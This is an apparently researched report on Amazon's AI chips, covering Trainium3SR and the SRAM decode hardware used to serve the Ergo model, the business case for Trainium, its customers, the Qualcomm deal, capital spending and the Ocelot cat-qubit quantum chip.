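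DeSantis's organization was 11 months old when Amazon introduced Trainium3SR, the system that adds an SRAM chip to Trainium3. Amazon has not said when it started work on the SRAM chip, but it almost certainly did so before the reorganization. Even at the pace of the first TPU, a chip begun in January 2026 would have reached data centers around April 2027, and Xie and colleagues say SemiAnalysis described the system to some of its subscribers in early October 2026. AI agents may have shortened parts of the design work, as they did for Trainium4, but they can't do much to shorten manufacturing, which takes months.

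Trainium4 also predates the new organization, since AWS previewed it two weeks before Jassy's memo. DeSantis's group could still choose faster memory for it, improve its software and change the number of chips that work together. The first chip whose basic design FMR substantially influences will probably be Trainium4's successor, which is unlikely to arrive before 2028.

Co-design can work much faster in the other direction. Within a few months, a model team can study a finished chip and choose a model design that runs well on it. If co-design helped Ergo, it was probably mostly this kind. Prasad's team could have done the same by asking Annapurna for advice, without any reorganization.

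### Prefill and decode

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the hardware processes the whole prompt and stores the keys and values that attention will need later. It can process thousands of tokens together because the prompt already exists. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it.

As a result, the two stages strain different parts of a chip. Ergo's four-bit version is 626 gigabytes, or about 0.57 bytes per parameter, so the 55 billion parameters it uses for one token take up about 31 gigabytes. The table below shows how long a 64-chip Trainium3 UltraServer would need, at its maximum speeds, to process a prompt of 142,000 tokens (the median in the AgentX test) and to generate a single token of the answer. These times exclude the comparisons involved in attention.

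| | Prefill, 142,000 tokens together | Decode, one token for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 97 milliseconds | 0.0007 milliseconds |
| Fetching parameters | 2 milliseconds | 0.1 milliseconds |

Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would cut the time for this prefill nearly in half, because the arithmetic takes about 50 times as long as the fetching. It would barely speed up the decode, where the fetching takes about 150 times as long as the arithmetic.

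Serving many users at once narrows the gap in decode, but an operator who wants very fast answers has to serve users in small groups, which leaves most of an ordinary AI chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

### One request through Trainium3SR

Trainium3SR uses Trainium3 for prefill and a new chip that keeps its data in SRAM for decode. Data in SRAM has almost no distance to travel, but SRAM takes up a lot of space because each bit normally needs six transistors, while a bit in HBM needs one transistor and a tiny capacitor. If an SRAM chip held half a gigabyte, storing all of Ergo's parameters would take about 1,250 chips.

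With the division of work that Dotson describes, a request from a coding agent would go roughly like this:

1. The agent sends 142,000 tokens of instructions, code and earlier steps. The software checks which of them it has seen recently and finds the keys and values it stored for them.
2. The Trainium3 chips process the remaining tokens in large groups. They store new keys and values in every layer and calculate the first token of the answer.
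3. The system makes the keys and values available to the SRAM chips.
4. The SRAM chips take the latest token through all the layers. In each one, they compare it with the stored keys and run the experts that the router selects. At the end they choose the next token, and then they start again.
5. After about 444 tokens the answer is complete. The agent carries out the command in it, perhaps running a test, and sends the result back in a new request, which begins with prefill on Trainium3.

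Sending the keys and values from Trainium3 to the SRAM chips could cause a delay. If Ergo has 60 layers and stores 2,048 bytes per token in each, 142,000 tokens would take up about 4.4 gigabytes, because only the 15 global layers have to keep the whole history. A single Nitro connection at 200 gigabits per second would need 0.17 seconds to send that much, nearly as long as the SRAM chips would need to generate the whole answer. Engineers can avoid most of the delay by using many connections in parallel, or by sending one layer's keys and values while Trainium3 works on the next.

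Separating the stages also keeps one user's long prompt from interrupting the answers that others are waiting for, which can happen when one chip does both. Operators can get this benefit without a special decode chip by assigning some ordinary chips to prefill and others to decode. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Google's TPUv7, arranged this way, beat Nvidia's GB300 at every speed tested on the Chinese model Qwen3.5, with both chips using eight-bit numbers.

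### How much bandwidth Ergo needs

On Trainium3 alone, Ergo writes about 400 tokens per second. With the SRAM chips, it reaches peak speeds of up to 2,200, in a mode that Faisal says Amazon calls Ergo Turbo. If the hardware fetches 31 gigabytes of parameters for each token, the two speeds require:

- 400 × 31.3 gigabytes = 12.5 terabytes per second
- 2,200 × 31.3 gigabytes = 69 terabytes per second

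One Trainium3 chip can read at most 4.9 terabytes per second, so the slower speed would take three chips and the faster one would take 15. A 64-chip UltraServer can read 314 terabytes per second. In theory, it could reach 2,200 tokens per second without any SRAM chips.

At 2,200 tokens per second, the system has 0.45 milliseconds for each token. With 60 layers, that is less than 8 millionths of a second per layer, and in that time the chips have to fetch parameters, do the arithmetic and exchange results. Splitting the work among more chips makes the fetching faster, but messages still take time to travel, and each copy from memory has a fixed delay before it starts.

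Cost is the other problem, since hardly anyone would pay for a whole UltraServer to themselves. If 64 users share it and their tokens go to random experts, each round of decoding uses about 87% of the routed experts in every layer. The chips must then fetch nearly all 626 gigabytes each round, which takes about 2 milliseconds and limits every user to roughly 500 tokens per second. Amazon's figure of 400 is close to this limit, but that could be a coincidence, because Amazon may use a different number of chips or save time in other ways. Giving all 64 users 2,200 tokens per second this way would take about 280 Trainium3 chips running at full speed.

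### What the calculation leaves out

The parameters that matter most probably take up more than the average of 0.57 bytes each. Amazon's page for Ergo on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists 598 billion parameters rather than 1.1 trillion, probably because the site counts entries in the file, and the file packs two four-bit parameters into each one-byte entry. If the other entries are two bytes long and each holds one 16-bit parameter, a file of 626 billion bytes must have 28 billion of them (626 − 598). The remaining 570 billion bytes have room for about 1,073 billion four-bit parameters, allowing for a scaling factor that this format stores with every 32 of them. Together, the two kinds add up to the expected 1.1 trillion parameters.

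Developers usually keep the parts of a model that every token uses, such as attention, at higher precision. If FMR did this, each token would require reading 55 to 70 gigabytes of parameters instead of 31. That would roughly double the required bandwidth, to 22 to 28 terabytes per second at 400 tokens per second and 120 to 155 at 2,200.

Attention also has to fetch the context's stored keys and values, which adds to this. With the 60 layers assumed above, a history of 142,000 tokens adds about 10 terabytes per second at the faster speed. A full context of a million tokens would add about 70 terabytes per second, as much as the simple estimate for the parameters. These amounts would be four times as large if every layer were global, so Ergo's sliding-window layers help decoding a great deal.

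Speculative decoding can reduce the requirement by guessing several tokens at once. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens. The large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would read a short prompt, and keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects. According to vLLM (2026), this can yield several tokens per pass while preserving the large model's output behavior. In tests on AMD chips, the gain depended on the drafting method, the number of guesses, the model and the kind of work. If Ergo averaged three tokens per pass, it would need about 733 passes per second to write 2,200 tokens per second.

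In an ordinary transformer, the guesses need almost no extra fetching, because every token uses the same parameters. *The economics of speculative decoding* (2026) examines how a mixture of experts changes this. One token uses 8 of Ergo's routed experts in each layer. Five tokens, the latest one and four guesses, would use about 38 if the experts were chosen at random. For a single user, the hardware would then fetch nearly five times as many expert parameters to produce perhaps three tokens. Nearby tokens often share experts, so the actual increase is smaller. When many users share the chips, most of the experts are in use anyway, so the guesses add little fetching.

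These omissions can easily raise or lower the bandwidth requirement by a factor of two or three. There is still a reason for a separate decode chip, because decoding for a few users at a time needs very little arithmetic.

### Who gains from the extra speed

Trainium3SR was in limited preview in December 2026, with more capacity to come over the following months. Amazon had not yet announced a price for the faster mode, according to TrustList. The 2,200 figure is a peak, and customers should expect less on average.

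Faster decoding may make little difference to an agent that sends long prompts and gets short answers. Writing 444 tokens takes 1.1 seconds at the slower speed and 0.2 seconds at the faster one. But in the AgentX test, which used a different model, a tenth of requests to Trainium3 waited more than 4.5 seconds for their first token. With a 4.5-second wait, decoding more than five times as fast would cut the total time by 16%, from 5.6 seconds to 4.7. The new chips could also shorten the wait, since Trainium3 would have more time for prefill once it no longer handled decoding.

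Long answers benefit far more. A model that reasons for 20,000 tokens before replying would take 9 seconds instead of 50. A programmer will wait 9 seconds for a reply, but might start doing something else if it takes 50.

The time that the agent's tools take limits how much Ergo Turbo can speed up a whole task. Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes per task on Amazon's AI SWE test. If decoding accounted for half of that, Ergo Turbo would cut the total to about 8.5 minutes, making the task 1.7 times as fast.

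### Whether FMR designed Ergo for Trainium

Mzekandaba reports that Amazon describes Ergo as "co-designed and built using Trainium3SR". "Built using" is puzzling because Trainium3SR is an inference system and was barely available when Ergo came out. The phrase might refer to reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference, but more likely it loosely means that Amazon tuned Ergo to run on the system.

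Amazon was more specific in a statement that Herrera reports, saying it had post-trained Ergo on a mix of accelerators, or AI chips, that included Trainium. The other chips were probably Nvidia's, which AWS also has in large numbers. By Amazon's wording, Trainium could have done anywhere from 5% to 95% of the work. The statement also covers only post-training. Researchers have found Trainium hardest to use for pre-training, the long first stage on ordinary text. FMR may have mixed chips for practical reasons, such as which ones were available that month. Still, the team had to keep its model and software working on every kind of chip it used, which left it less freedom to tailor Ergo to one.

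Ergo's speed is the best evidence for co-design. Dotson writes that models of similar capacity generally run at less than half of Ergo's 400 tokens per second. Figures from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi give this some support. In June 2026 the company announced a special mode of its own trillion-parameter model that wrote over 1,000 tokens per second, about ten times as fast as the standard version, which puts the standard version at around 100. But an operator can make any model faster by giving it more chips or fewer users, so Amazon might just be running Ergo with more hardware per user. Ergo's low price makes this less likely, unless Amazon is selling it at a loss.

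The special mode also gives reason to doubt that co-design requires owning the chip. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) attributes the mode's speed to "extreme model-system codesign". Xiaomi did this work with a partner, TileRT, on commodity GPUs, which anyone can buy. The result is two and a half times as fast as Ergo on Trainium3 alone, though less than half as fast as Ergo Turbo. But Xiaomi offered the mode for only two weeks, by application, and charged three times the normal price.

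Several features of Ergo suit Trainium3, but FMR could have chosen them all without talking to Annapurna. Ergo's ReLU-squared activation is easy to apply while the data is still on the chip, but Nvidia's Nemotron models already used it. Its smallest download uses MXFP4, an open four-bit format that Trainium3 supports, rather than Nvidia's own NVFP4, but Kimi K3 uses MXFP4 too. Its sliding windows keep the stored context small, which saves memory on every chip.

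The number of active parameters is a more revealing choice, since it affects decode speed more than almost anything else. Ergo uses more than three times as many per token as Inkling 2 Small, and a team that cared most about fast decode would probably have chosen fewer. FMR evidently wanted the extra ability and relied on the hardware to make up for the slower decode. That could be a sensible trade for a team that knew an SRAM chip was coming, but a team that gave little thought to hardware could have made the same choice.

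Ergo's conventional architecture is equally hard to interpret. A model designed specifically for Trainium should have some unusual features, and Ergo has few. But getting an unusual operation to run well on a chip with immature software can take months, so avoiding such operations is also a way to fit the model to the chip.

Because the weights are public, outsiders can test this by running Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro on both Trainium3 and the GB300, with the same number of users and equally well-tuned software. If Ergo were twice as fast as Kimi on Trainium3 but only 1.2 times as fast on the GB300, its fit with Amazon's chip would account for a factor of about 1.7. If it were twice as fast on both, its advantage would come from being a more efficient model, not from its fit with the chip.

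### Learning from customers

Amazon's chip designers can learn what large models need from Anthropic as well as from FMR. Chen and Patel write that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve Claude to customers and to generate the attempts that reinforcement learning requires. Anthropic runs stronger models than Ergo and has used Trainium for longer. When FMR and Anthropic disagree about what a future chip should do, Annapurna has good commercial reasons to listen to Anthropic.

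Trainium3's best public result also came from running another company's model. In the AgentX test, the chip ran GLM, which Z.ai presumably designed without considering Trainium3. Nvidia has done even better without a leading model of its own.

But Anthropic also buys Google's TPUs, according to Shan and colleagues, so it has reason to design models that run well on both companies' chips and to be careful about what it tells either supplier. FMR, by contrast, can show Annapurna its failed experiments and its plans for models two generations away. It can also train small models to test whether a proposed chip feature is worth having, which few customers would do as a favor. These are good reasons to keep a model team close to the chip designers, even if most of the chips end up running Claude.

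### The comparison with Google

Google has designed models and chips together for much longer than Amazon. It has used TPUs in its own data centers since 2015 and trains its Gemini models on them. Its researchers could design models for chips they knew well, and its chip designers could watch those models run. Google had repeated this process several times by the time Amazon set up DeSantis's organization. Amazon had designed Trainium3 before its model builders and chip designers shared a manager.

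The latest evidence on TPUs comes from Shan and colleagues, who used AgentX to test TPUv7 on four models from other companies. On GLM-5.2 with eight-bit numbers, the chip produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's B200 and B300 and AMD's MI355X. It was competitive with Nvidia's GB300 on Kimi K3, and it was also competitive on Meta's Muse Spark Open, "even though the architecture was co-designed for GPUs".

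The Muse result suggests that a good AI chip doesn't need a model made for it, at least to be competitive on price. Most large models are transformers that mostly run the same few operations, so a chip that is good for one is usually good for the others. Muse might have done better if Meta had designed it for TPUs. Outsiders can't easily measure how much Google gains from designing Gemini and TPUs together, because Google doesn't release Gemini's weights, so nobody else can run it on Nvidia's chips for comparison.

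Google got this far without putting models and chips under one manager, as Jassy has done at Amazon. Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, while a separate infrastructure group has traditionally designed the TPUs, and the two have had no common manager below the chief executive. Amazon was organized in roughly the same way before December 2025. A shared manager may speed up some decisions, but Google's experience suggests that co-design depends more on engineers working together through several generations of chips.

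## The chip business, its customers and its costs

Amazon earns money from its chips without selling them. AWS rents out servers containing them by the hour and also uses them to run models on Bedrock. Much of the benefit is the money Amazon saves by not having to buy other chips. Amazon's (2026) summary of Jassy's April 2026 letter to shareholders gives his forecast that Trainium would save "tens of billions of capex dollars per year" once in use at scale. Capex, or capital expenditure, is spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips.

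### What a chip is worth to AWS

The price of an Nvidia GPU covers manufacturing, Nvidia's research and a large profit. When Annapurna designs the chip, Amazon pays for the manufacturing and its own research but not for another chip designer's profit. It can keep the difference or pass some of it on to customers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AWS can buy a GPU for $30,000 or make an equally fast chip for $12,000. Either one costs $10,000 in power, space and maintenance over five years, and customers rent it for 35,000 hours, about 80% of that time.

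| | Bought GPU | Amazon's own chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | $30,000 | $12,000 |
| Power, space and maintenance | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost per rented hour | $1.14 | $0.63 |
| Rental price per hour | $1.80 | $1.35 |
| Profit per hour | $0.66 | $0.72 |

The customer pays 25% less for the same work, and AWS still earns slightly more per hour. SemiAnalysis estimates a somewhat larger cost gap for real chips, with an hour of Nvidia's GB300 costing 2.2 times as much as an hour of Trainium3.

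The table leaves out the cost of designing the chip. If that were $1 billion, Amazon would have to install about 56,000 chips, at a saving of $18,000 each, to recover it. Few companies need that many, but Amazon (2026) reported in its first-quarter results that it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips in twelve months, over half of them Trainium.

Customers' savings are harder to check. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the October earnings call, reports that customers saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter by using Graviton and Trainium. The figure is plausible, because the chip business was bringing in roughly $6 billion a quarter in July, and customers would be saving nearly $2 billion if the same work cost 30% more on other chips. But Amazon usually claims an advantage of about 30% for its chips and may have calculated the savings from that claim, in which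 case the $2 billion is not separate evidence for it.

### How big the business is

Amazon measures the chip business by its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In February 2026 Amazon put the combined run rate of Trainium and Graviton at over $10 billion. The April figure was over $20 billion, and in July Amazon (2026) reported over $25 billion.

The April figure also includes Nitro, so revenue didn't double between February and April. In an earnings call excerpt published by Amazon (2026), Jassy said growth that quarter was nearly 40%. The run rate including Nitro must therefore have been about $14 billion at the end of 2025. Growing from that to $25 billion in half a year is still very fast.

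By July, the chips accounted for about 15% of AWS's revenue, which Fortune (2026) reported was running at $169 billion a year. That share depends on how Amazon divides the rent for a server among its chips, memory, building and software. The division is especially arbitrary for Nitro, because every EC2 server contains Nitro cards and customers don't rent them separately.

Jassy also said that the run rate would be about $50 billion if the chip business were a separate company that sold this year's chips to AWS and others. The two figures differ because a company that sells a chip records the whole price at once, while AWS records the rent over five or six years. In a fast-growing business, the chips made this year are worth much more than this year's rent. But most of the $50 billion would come from AWS, so it would move money within Amazon rather than bring in more.

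eWeek's *Amazon in Talks to Sell Custom AI Chips* compares these figures with Nvidia's revenue of $81.6 billion in a single quarter. At that rate Nvidia would take in about $326 billion a year, six and a half times Amazon's hypothetical $50 billion. eWeek credits the $20 billion run rate to Trainium alone, which makes Amazon look like a stronger rival in AI chips than it is.

Future revenue looks much larger. In April Jassy reported that customers had committed to spend more than $225 billion on Trainium. According to 鲍, Jassy said in October that commitments for Trainium and for Graviton had each grown more than twentyfold in a year. Some of Graviton's growth comes from Meta, which agreed to use tens of millions of Graviton cores to run AI agents.

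鲍 also reports that AWS was charging more for short-term use of older Trainium chips than it had in the first half of the year. That is encouraging for Amazon, which expects its chips to earn money for five or six years. If older chips lost their value as soon as a new generation arrived, the savings in the illustration would shrink quickly.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic is one of two customers that account for much of the demand for Trainium, and it already uses the chips to train and run Claude. In April 2026 Amazon announced that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts of current and future Trainium chips.

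OpenAI's first contract with AWS, in November 2025, was for $38 billion. Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* called it "a pretty small deal" next to OpenAI's $300 billion deal with Oracle and $250 billion deal with Microsoft. It said the main attraction was that OpenAI could use AWS's capacity right away. By April 2026 OpenAI had committed over $100 billion more. It had also agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium, with deliveries starting to build up in 2027.

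A gigawatt measures the electricity that the chips and their equipment use. If each chip needed 1,500 watts, including its share of networking and cooling, two gigawatts would run about 1.3 million chips and five would run about 3.3 million. The two agreements total up to seven gigawatts, compared with the 3.9 gigawatts AWS added for all its customers in 2025. Anthropic could use less than its maximum of five.

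These commitments depend on the customers' ability to pay. In April Jassy cited reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a revenue run rate approaching $30 billion. OpenAI's commitments to Oracle, Microsoft and AWS came to nearly $690 billion, or about 23 years of revenue at that rate. OpenAI will pay over many years and expects to grow enormously, but it can't meet those commitments without growth or a great deal of new investment. If OpenAI fell short, AWS could probably rent the chips to someone else while they remained scarce, but it would have much more trouble if demand for AI had fallen everywhere.

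AWS has other customers. Its backlog, the future revenue its customers have agreed to, rose from $496 billion at the end of June to $578 billion at the end of September. If the backlog included all of April's Trainium commitments, they would have made up about 45% of the June total.

### Selling Trainium outside AWS

Amazon went from considering selling its chips to planning sales in about six months. In his April letter, Jassy called it "quite possible" that Amazon would sell racks of them to other companies. On 18 June, DeSantis confirmed in Paris that talks had begun, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon in Talks to Sell Chips in Bid to Undercut Nvidia* (2026), but he didn't name any potential customers. By October, 鲍 reports, Jassy had said that customers kept urging Amazon to offer Trainium outside AWS and that sales would start at the end of 2027.

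The timing depends partly on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures advanced chips for Amazon, Nvidia, AMD, Google and others. Its production capacity is limited, and customers reserve it far in advance. Chen (2026), in *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*, cites TSMC's capacity as the reason Amazon chose to start selling chips.

In the earlier illustration, renting out Amazon's own chip for five years earns a profit of about $25,000. To earn as much by selling it, Amazon would have to charge about $37,000, more than the competing GPU costs. Selling chips makes little sense while AWS can rent out every chip it gets. According to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026), Jassy expects AWS to be short of capacity in both 2026 and 2027.

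Selling chips to outside customers becomes attractive if Amazon can get more chips from TSMC than AWS has power and buildings for. A buyer with its own data center supplies both, and Amazon gets its money immediately. Outside orders would also let Amazon reserve more of TSMC's capacity with less risk of having chips left over.

Selling hardware involves a lot of work that AWS avoids by renting it out. AWS controls everything around a Trainium chip, including the building, the cooling, the Nitro cards and the software that assigns jobs to servers. If a chip fails, AWS can move the customer's work to another and replace the broken one later. An outside buyer needs a complete system that works with the buyer's own power supply, network and software. It also expects a warranty, spare parts, quick visits from technicians and years of updates. A company that has bought a chip will also want to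 decide when to retire it, as AWS does with the chips it rents out.

Amazon has started to prepare for some of this, though not necessarily for outside sales. 鲍 reports that Amazon has made TorchNeuron, the software that runs PyTorch programs on Trainium, open source. Buyers will be able to read and fix it without waiting for Amazon. In September, Amazon (2026) announced that the manufacturer Wiwynn would expand a Texas plant that builds Amazon's custom hardware, creating nearly 1,000 jobs. That hardware is for Amazon's own infrastructure, but a company that wants to sell racks needs factories that can build them in volume.

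Selling chips also works against Jassy's argument for the cloud. He says customers keep their data on AWS, run AI close to it, and then pay for more storage and ordinary computing. A company that installs Trainium in its own building may buy none of those services. The best buyers for Amazon would be those that would not have moved their work to AWS anyway, such as governments with strict rules about where their data is kept.

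### The Qualcomm agreement

On 8 September 2026 Amazon agreed to buy AI chips and networking technology from Qualcomm, an American company best known for mobile phone chips. *Qualcomm inks AI chip, optical networking deal with Amazon* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the two companies will develop several generations of custom chips for inference.

The networking part covers two technologies. SerDes combines many parallel streams of data inside a chip into a single fast stream that is easier to send elsewhere. A digital signal processor prepares data to travel as light over fiber-optic cable. Lilly (2026) reports in *Qualcomm Strikes Major Amazon AWS Deal For Custom AI Data Center Chips* that the companies will also develop optical links that carry 1.6 terabits per second.

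Qualcomm also gave Amazon a warrant, the right to buy up to 25 million Qualcomm shares on agreed terms. The shares were worth $4 billion at the time. Amazon gains the right in stages through 2036, and some of those stages depend on its buying up to $60 billion of Qualcomm's products. Lilly's article describes this as a commitment by Amazon, but Deutscher's account suggests that it is a target, and that Amazon could buy much less and receive fewer shares.

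The warrant works like a discount. If Amazon bought the full $60 billion and paid almost nothing for the shares, it would receive shares worth about 7% of what it spent, at September's share price. The discount would be smaller if Amazon had to pay a substantial price for the shares, and larger if the share price rose.

The networking technology complements Trainium. The inference chips are more surprising, because Trainium is best at inference. DeSantis has said he expects AI chips to become more specialized, and Annapurna may not have enough engineers to design all of them. Qualcomm's long experience designing chips for battery-powered phones could help where power is scarce. A second designer also gives Amazon an alternative if a generation of Trainium is late.

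A less flattering explanation for the Qualcomm agreement is that AWS wants an alternative to Annapurna. Prasad Kalyanaraman, an AWS vice president, commented on the agreement for AWS, which no longer manages the chip designers. Having Qualcomm as a second supplier would strengthen AWS's position when it negotiates with DeSantis over chips. This explanation is speculative, and Amazon as a whole benefits from Trainium's success either way.

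### Spending and cash

Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on capital expenditure across the company in 2026 and considerably more in 2027. The $220 billion includes robots and satellites as well as semiconductors, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026). Most of the money goes to AWS, but Millward's *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (2026) overstates AWS's share by attributing the whole sum to it.

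Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025 and planned in February to spend $200 billion in 2026. In July it raised that plan by $20 billion, mainly because memory chips had become more expensive. Designing its own chips does little to protect Amazon from higher memory prices, since it still has to buy the 144 gigabytes of memory for each Trainium3 chip.

The $220 billion figure may be too low. Amazon spent about $43 billion in the first quarter, $53 billion in the second and $76 billion in the third, or $172 billion in total. To stay at $220 billion, it would have to cut spending to about $48 billion in the fourth quarter. That is possible, because payments for buildings and chips can vary widely from quarter to quarter, but it would be a sharp drop for a company that can't keep up with demand.

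In the year to September 2026, Amazon's operations produced $168.3 billion in cash, but the company spent about $210.7 billion on property and equipment, net of proceeds from sales and incentives, according to its third-quarter results (Amazon, 2026). That left a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion, compared with an inflow of $14.8 billion a year earlier. This figure is also company-wide, so it doesn't show whether the chip business alone brings in more cash than it uses.

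That negative free cash flow excludes money spent on acquisitions and on stakes in private companies. Amazon spent $39.8 billion on these and similar items in the first half of 2026, and took on $67 billion of new long-term debt over the same six months.

Yet Amazon's operating margin in the third quarter was 13.9%, the highest it has ever reported. This is possible because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. If AWS pays $12,000 upfront for a chip that lasts six years, it deducts only $2,000 a year from its profit. AWS also pays for land, power and equipment 6 to 24 months before it can start billing customers. The faster it expands, the worse its cash flow looks compared with its profit.

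Jassy argues that the cash will come back once revenue grows faster than spending, as it did after AWS's first big expansion. He told analysts in October that Amazon had planned its spending for the next eight to ten quarters and knew of demand for the largest projects into 2029. This makes AWS less likely to build data centers nobody wants. But the first expansion served a very wide range of companies, while this one relies heavily on two AI developers that are still spending investors' money, including Amazon's.

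### Customers, suppliers and rivals

Amazon has agreed to invest up to $33 billion in Anthropic and up to $50 billion in OpenAI, though much of that money depends on conditions. Amazon also rents computing power to both, sells their models on Bedrock and competes with them through Ergo. In the second quarter of 2026 it recorded $53.4 billion of other income, mostly from its investments in Anthropic. That was nearly twice the $27.5 billion it earned from running its businesses.

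| Company | What Amazon supplies | What Amazon gets besides payment | Where they compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trainium and other cloud services | A stake, and Claude for Bedrock | Claude and Ergo |
| OpenAI | Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and other cloud services | A stake, and GPT models for Bedrock | GPT and Ergo |
| Nvidia | Cloud services | GPUs | GPUs and Trainium, Nemotron and Ergo |
| Qualcomm | Cloud services | Chips, networking technology and a warrant | Inference chips |

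Amazon's investments in Anthropic reduce the conflict between selling Claude and selling Ergo. If a customer prefers Claude, Amazon earns money from the computing and its stake also benefits, so it has little reason to make Claude hard to buy. But the investments concentrate Amazon's risk, because trouble at Anthropic would hurt its stake, its Trainium contract and one of the most important products on Bedrock.

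Deciding who gets scarce chips is a harder problem. Jassy wrote that two large customers had asked to buy all of AWS's Graviton capacity for 2026, and that Amazon had refused because others needed it. Amazon faces the same problem with Trainium, because its own model team, FMR, competes for the chips with customers such as Anthropic. Giving FMR too few would put its models further behind, but giving it too many would mean turning away paying customers, who might go to Google.

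Another concern is how Amazon handles customers' information. Amazon promises not to use Bedrock customers' prompts and answers to train its base models, or to share them with the companies that supply the models. But Anthropic, as a Trainium customer, has to tell Annapurna's engineers something about its next models to get a chip that suits them, and since December 2025 those engineers have had the same boss as the team building Ergo. Amazon can keep the two groups' information apart, but strict separation would make co-design harder.

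Amazon competes with Nvidia but still needs to buy its chips. It plans to install more than a million Nvidia GPUs from 2026 onward. In April, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Jassy said that most of the AI chips coming in were Trainium but that Amazon continued to "order substantial quantities" from Nvidia. A good Trainium chip gives Amazon more bargaining power over Nvidia's prices. Nvidia has little reason to put Amazon first when its newest GPUs are scarce, but it would be reluctant to lose such a large customer.

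Jassy responds that customers want choice and will use many models and chips. He told analysts in October that "there is not one tool to rule the world", and predicted that within two or three years six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of workloads. He gave the example of TensorFlow, Google's software for building AI models, which many people expected to dominate before PyTorch overtook it.

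Bedrock supports his view of models, since it sells Claude, GPT, Grok, Kimi and GLM, and customers already use different models for different jobs. The history of chips supports it less well. Jassy acknowledges in his letter that virtually all AI work so far has run on Nvidia's chips, and that nearly all ordinary cloud computing ran on Intel's until Graviton arrived in 2018. Customers presumably wanted a choice all along in both cases, but for years they had no good alternative.

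## Quantum computing

DeSantis's quantum researchers also design chips, but Amazon doesn't yet rent these to customers. Ocelot, which AWS introduced in February 2025, is a laboratory prototype that can store one unit of quantum information for a small fraction of a second. The AWS Center for Quantum Computing, at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), built it to test a cheaper way to handle errors, the main obstacle to useful quantum computers.

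### What a quantum computer would do better

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both states. Physicists write the combination as a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ and call a and b amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and destroys the combination.

A group of qubits has an amplitude for every possible string of 0s and 1s. Fifty qubits have 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, about a thousand trillion. An ordinary computer would need 18 million gigabytes to store them at 16 bytes each, and every extra qubit doubles that amount. The electrons in a molecule are hard to simulate for the same reason, so chemists usually have to use approximations. A quantum computer could represent the electrons with qubits, which follow the same physical laws.

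This doesn't make it faster at everything. Measuring 50 qubits gives only one of about a thousand trillion possible strings of 50 bits. A quantum algorithm has to make the positive and negative amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out, and researchers know how to do that only for certain problems. One is factoring large numbers, which would break the widely used RSA encryption. According to 财联社's *亚马逊高管首谈量子技术前景* (2026), DeSantis in June 2026 called it a common misconception that quantum computers are just faster computers, and expected the first breakthroughs in chemistry and materials science.

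### Bit flips and phase flips

Heat, vibration, radio signals and cosmic rays can all disturb a qubit. The disturbances cause two basic kinds of error:

- A bit flip swaps the amplitudes, turning 0.8|0⟩ + 0.6|1⟩ into 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩.
- A phase flip reverses the sign of the second amplitude, giving 0.8|0⟩ − 0.6|1⟩.

A phase flip doesn't change the probabilities of measuring 0 or 1 immediately afterward, but the wrong sign spoils the cancellation that the algorithm relies on later. Ordinary bits can't have this kind of error.

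Putterman, Noh and colleagues (2024) write in *Hardware-efficient quantum error correction via concatenated bosonic qubits*, the main Ocelot paper, that the known algorithms for important problems need trillions of operations without an error. If one operation in a thousand goes wrong, a calculation of 700 operations will probably contain an error. Oskar Painter, who leads AWS's quantum hardware work, told Caltech (2025) that error rates need to be "about a billion times better than they are today".

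Better components alone are unlikely to close a gap that large. Researchers therefore build logical qubits, each of which spreads one qubit's information over several physical ones so that software can find and correct errors. To correct both kinds of error, they usually use a surface code, which arranges the physical qubits in a two-dimensional grid. A common version uses d² qubits for data and d² − 1 to check them, where d is the code's distance, a measure of how many errors it can withstand. This version needs 49 qubits at distance 5 and 241 at distance 11.

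A code that corrects only one kind of error can arrange its qubits in a line, with d data qubits and d − 1 check qubits for distance d. It needs 9 qubits at distance 5 and 21 at distance 11. Amazon plans to make bit flips so rare in the hardware that such a code, correcting only phase flips, is nearly enough.

### How a cat qubit works

Each of Ocelot's data qubits is a superconducting circuit in which microwave energy oscillates more than five billion times per second. The 0 and 1 states are the same oscillation half a cycle apart, so one peaks when the other is at its lowest point. Physicists call this a cat qubit, after Schrödinger's thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead, because the circuit can be in a combination of the two oscillations.

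The stronger the oscillation, the more noise it takes to turn it into its opposite. Physicists measure its strength by the average number of photons, the smallest units of microwave energy, in the circuit. As that number rises, bit flips become exponentially rarer. *Quantum Computing Technology Roadmaps and Capability Assessment for Scientific Computing* (2025) describes the same property in the machines of Alice & Bob, a Paris start-up that also uses cat qubits.

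However, phase flips become more common. The combination |0⟩ + |1⟩ contains only even numbers of photons, and |0⟩ − |1⟩ contains only odd numbers. Losing one photon turns each into the other, which is a phase flip. A circuit with twice as many photons loses them twice as often, so it has twice as many phase flips.

The oscillation would also die away without a supply of energy, so Ocelot connects each cat qubit to a buffer circuit that adds and removes photons in pairs. This keeps the oscillation at the right strength without changing an even number of photons to an odd one.

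### Correcting errors by majority vote

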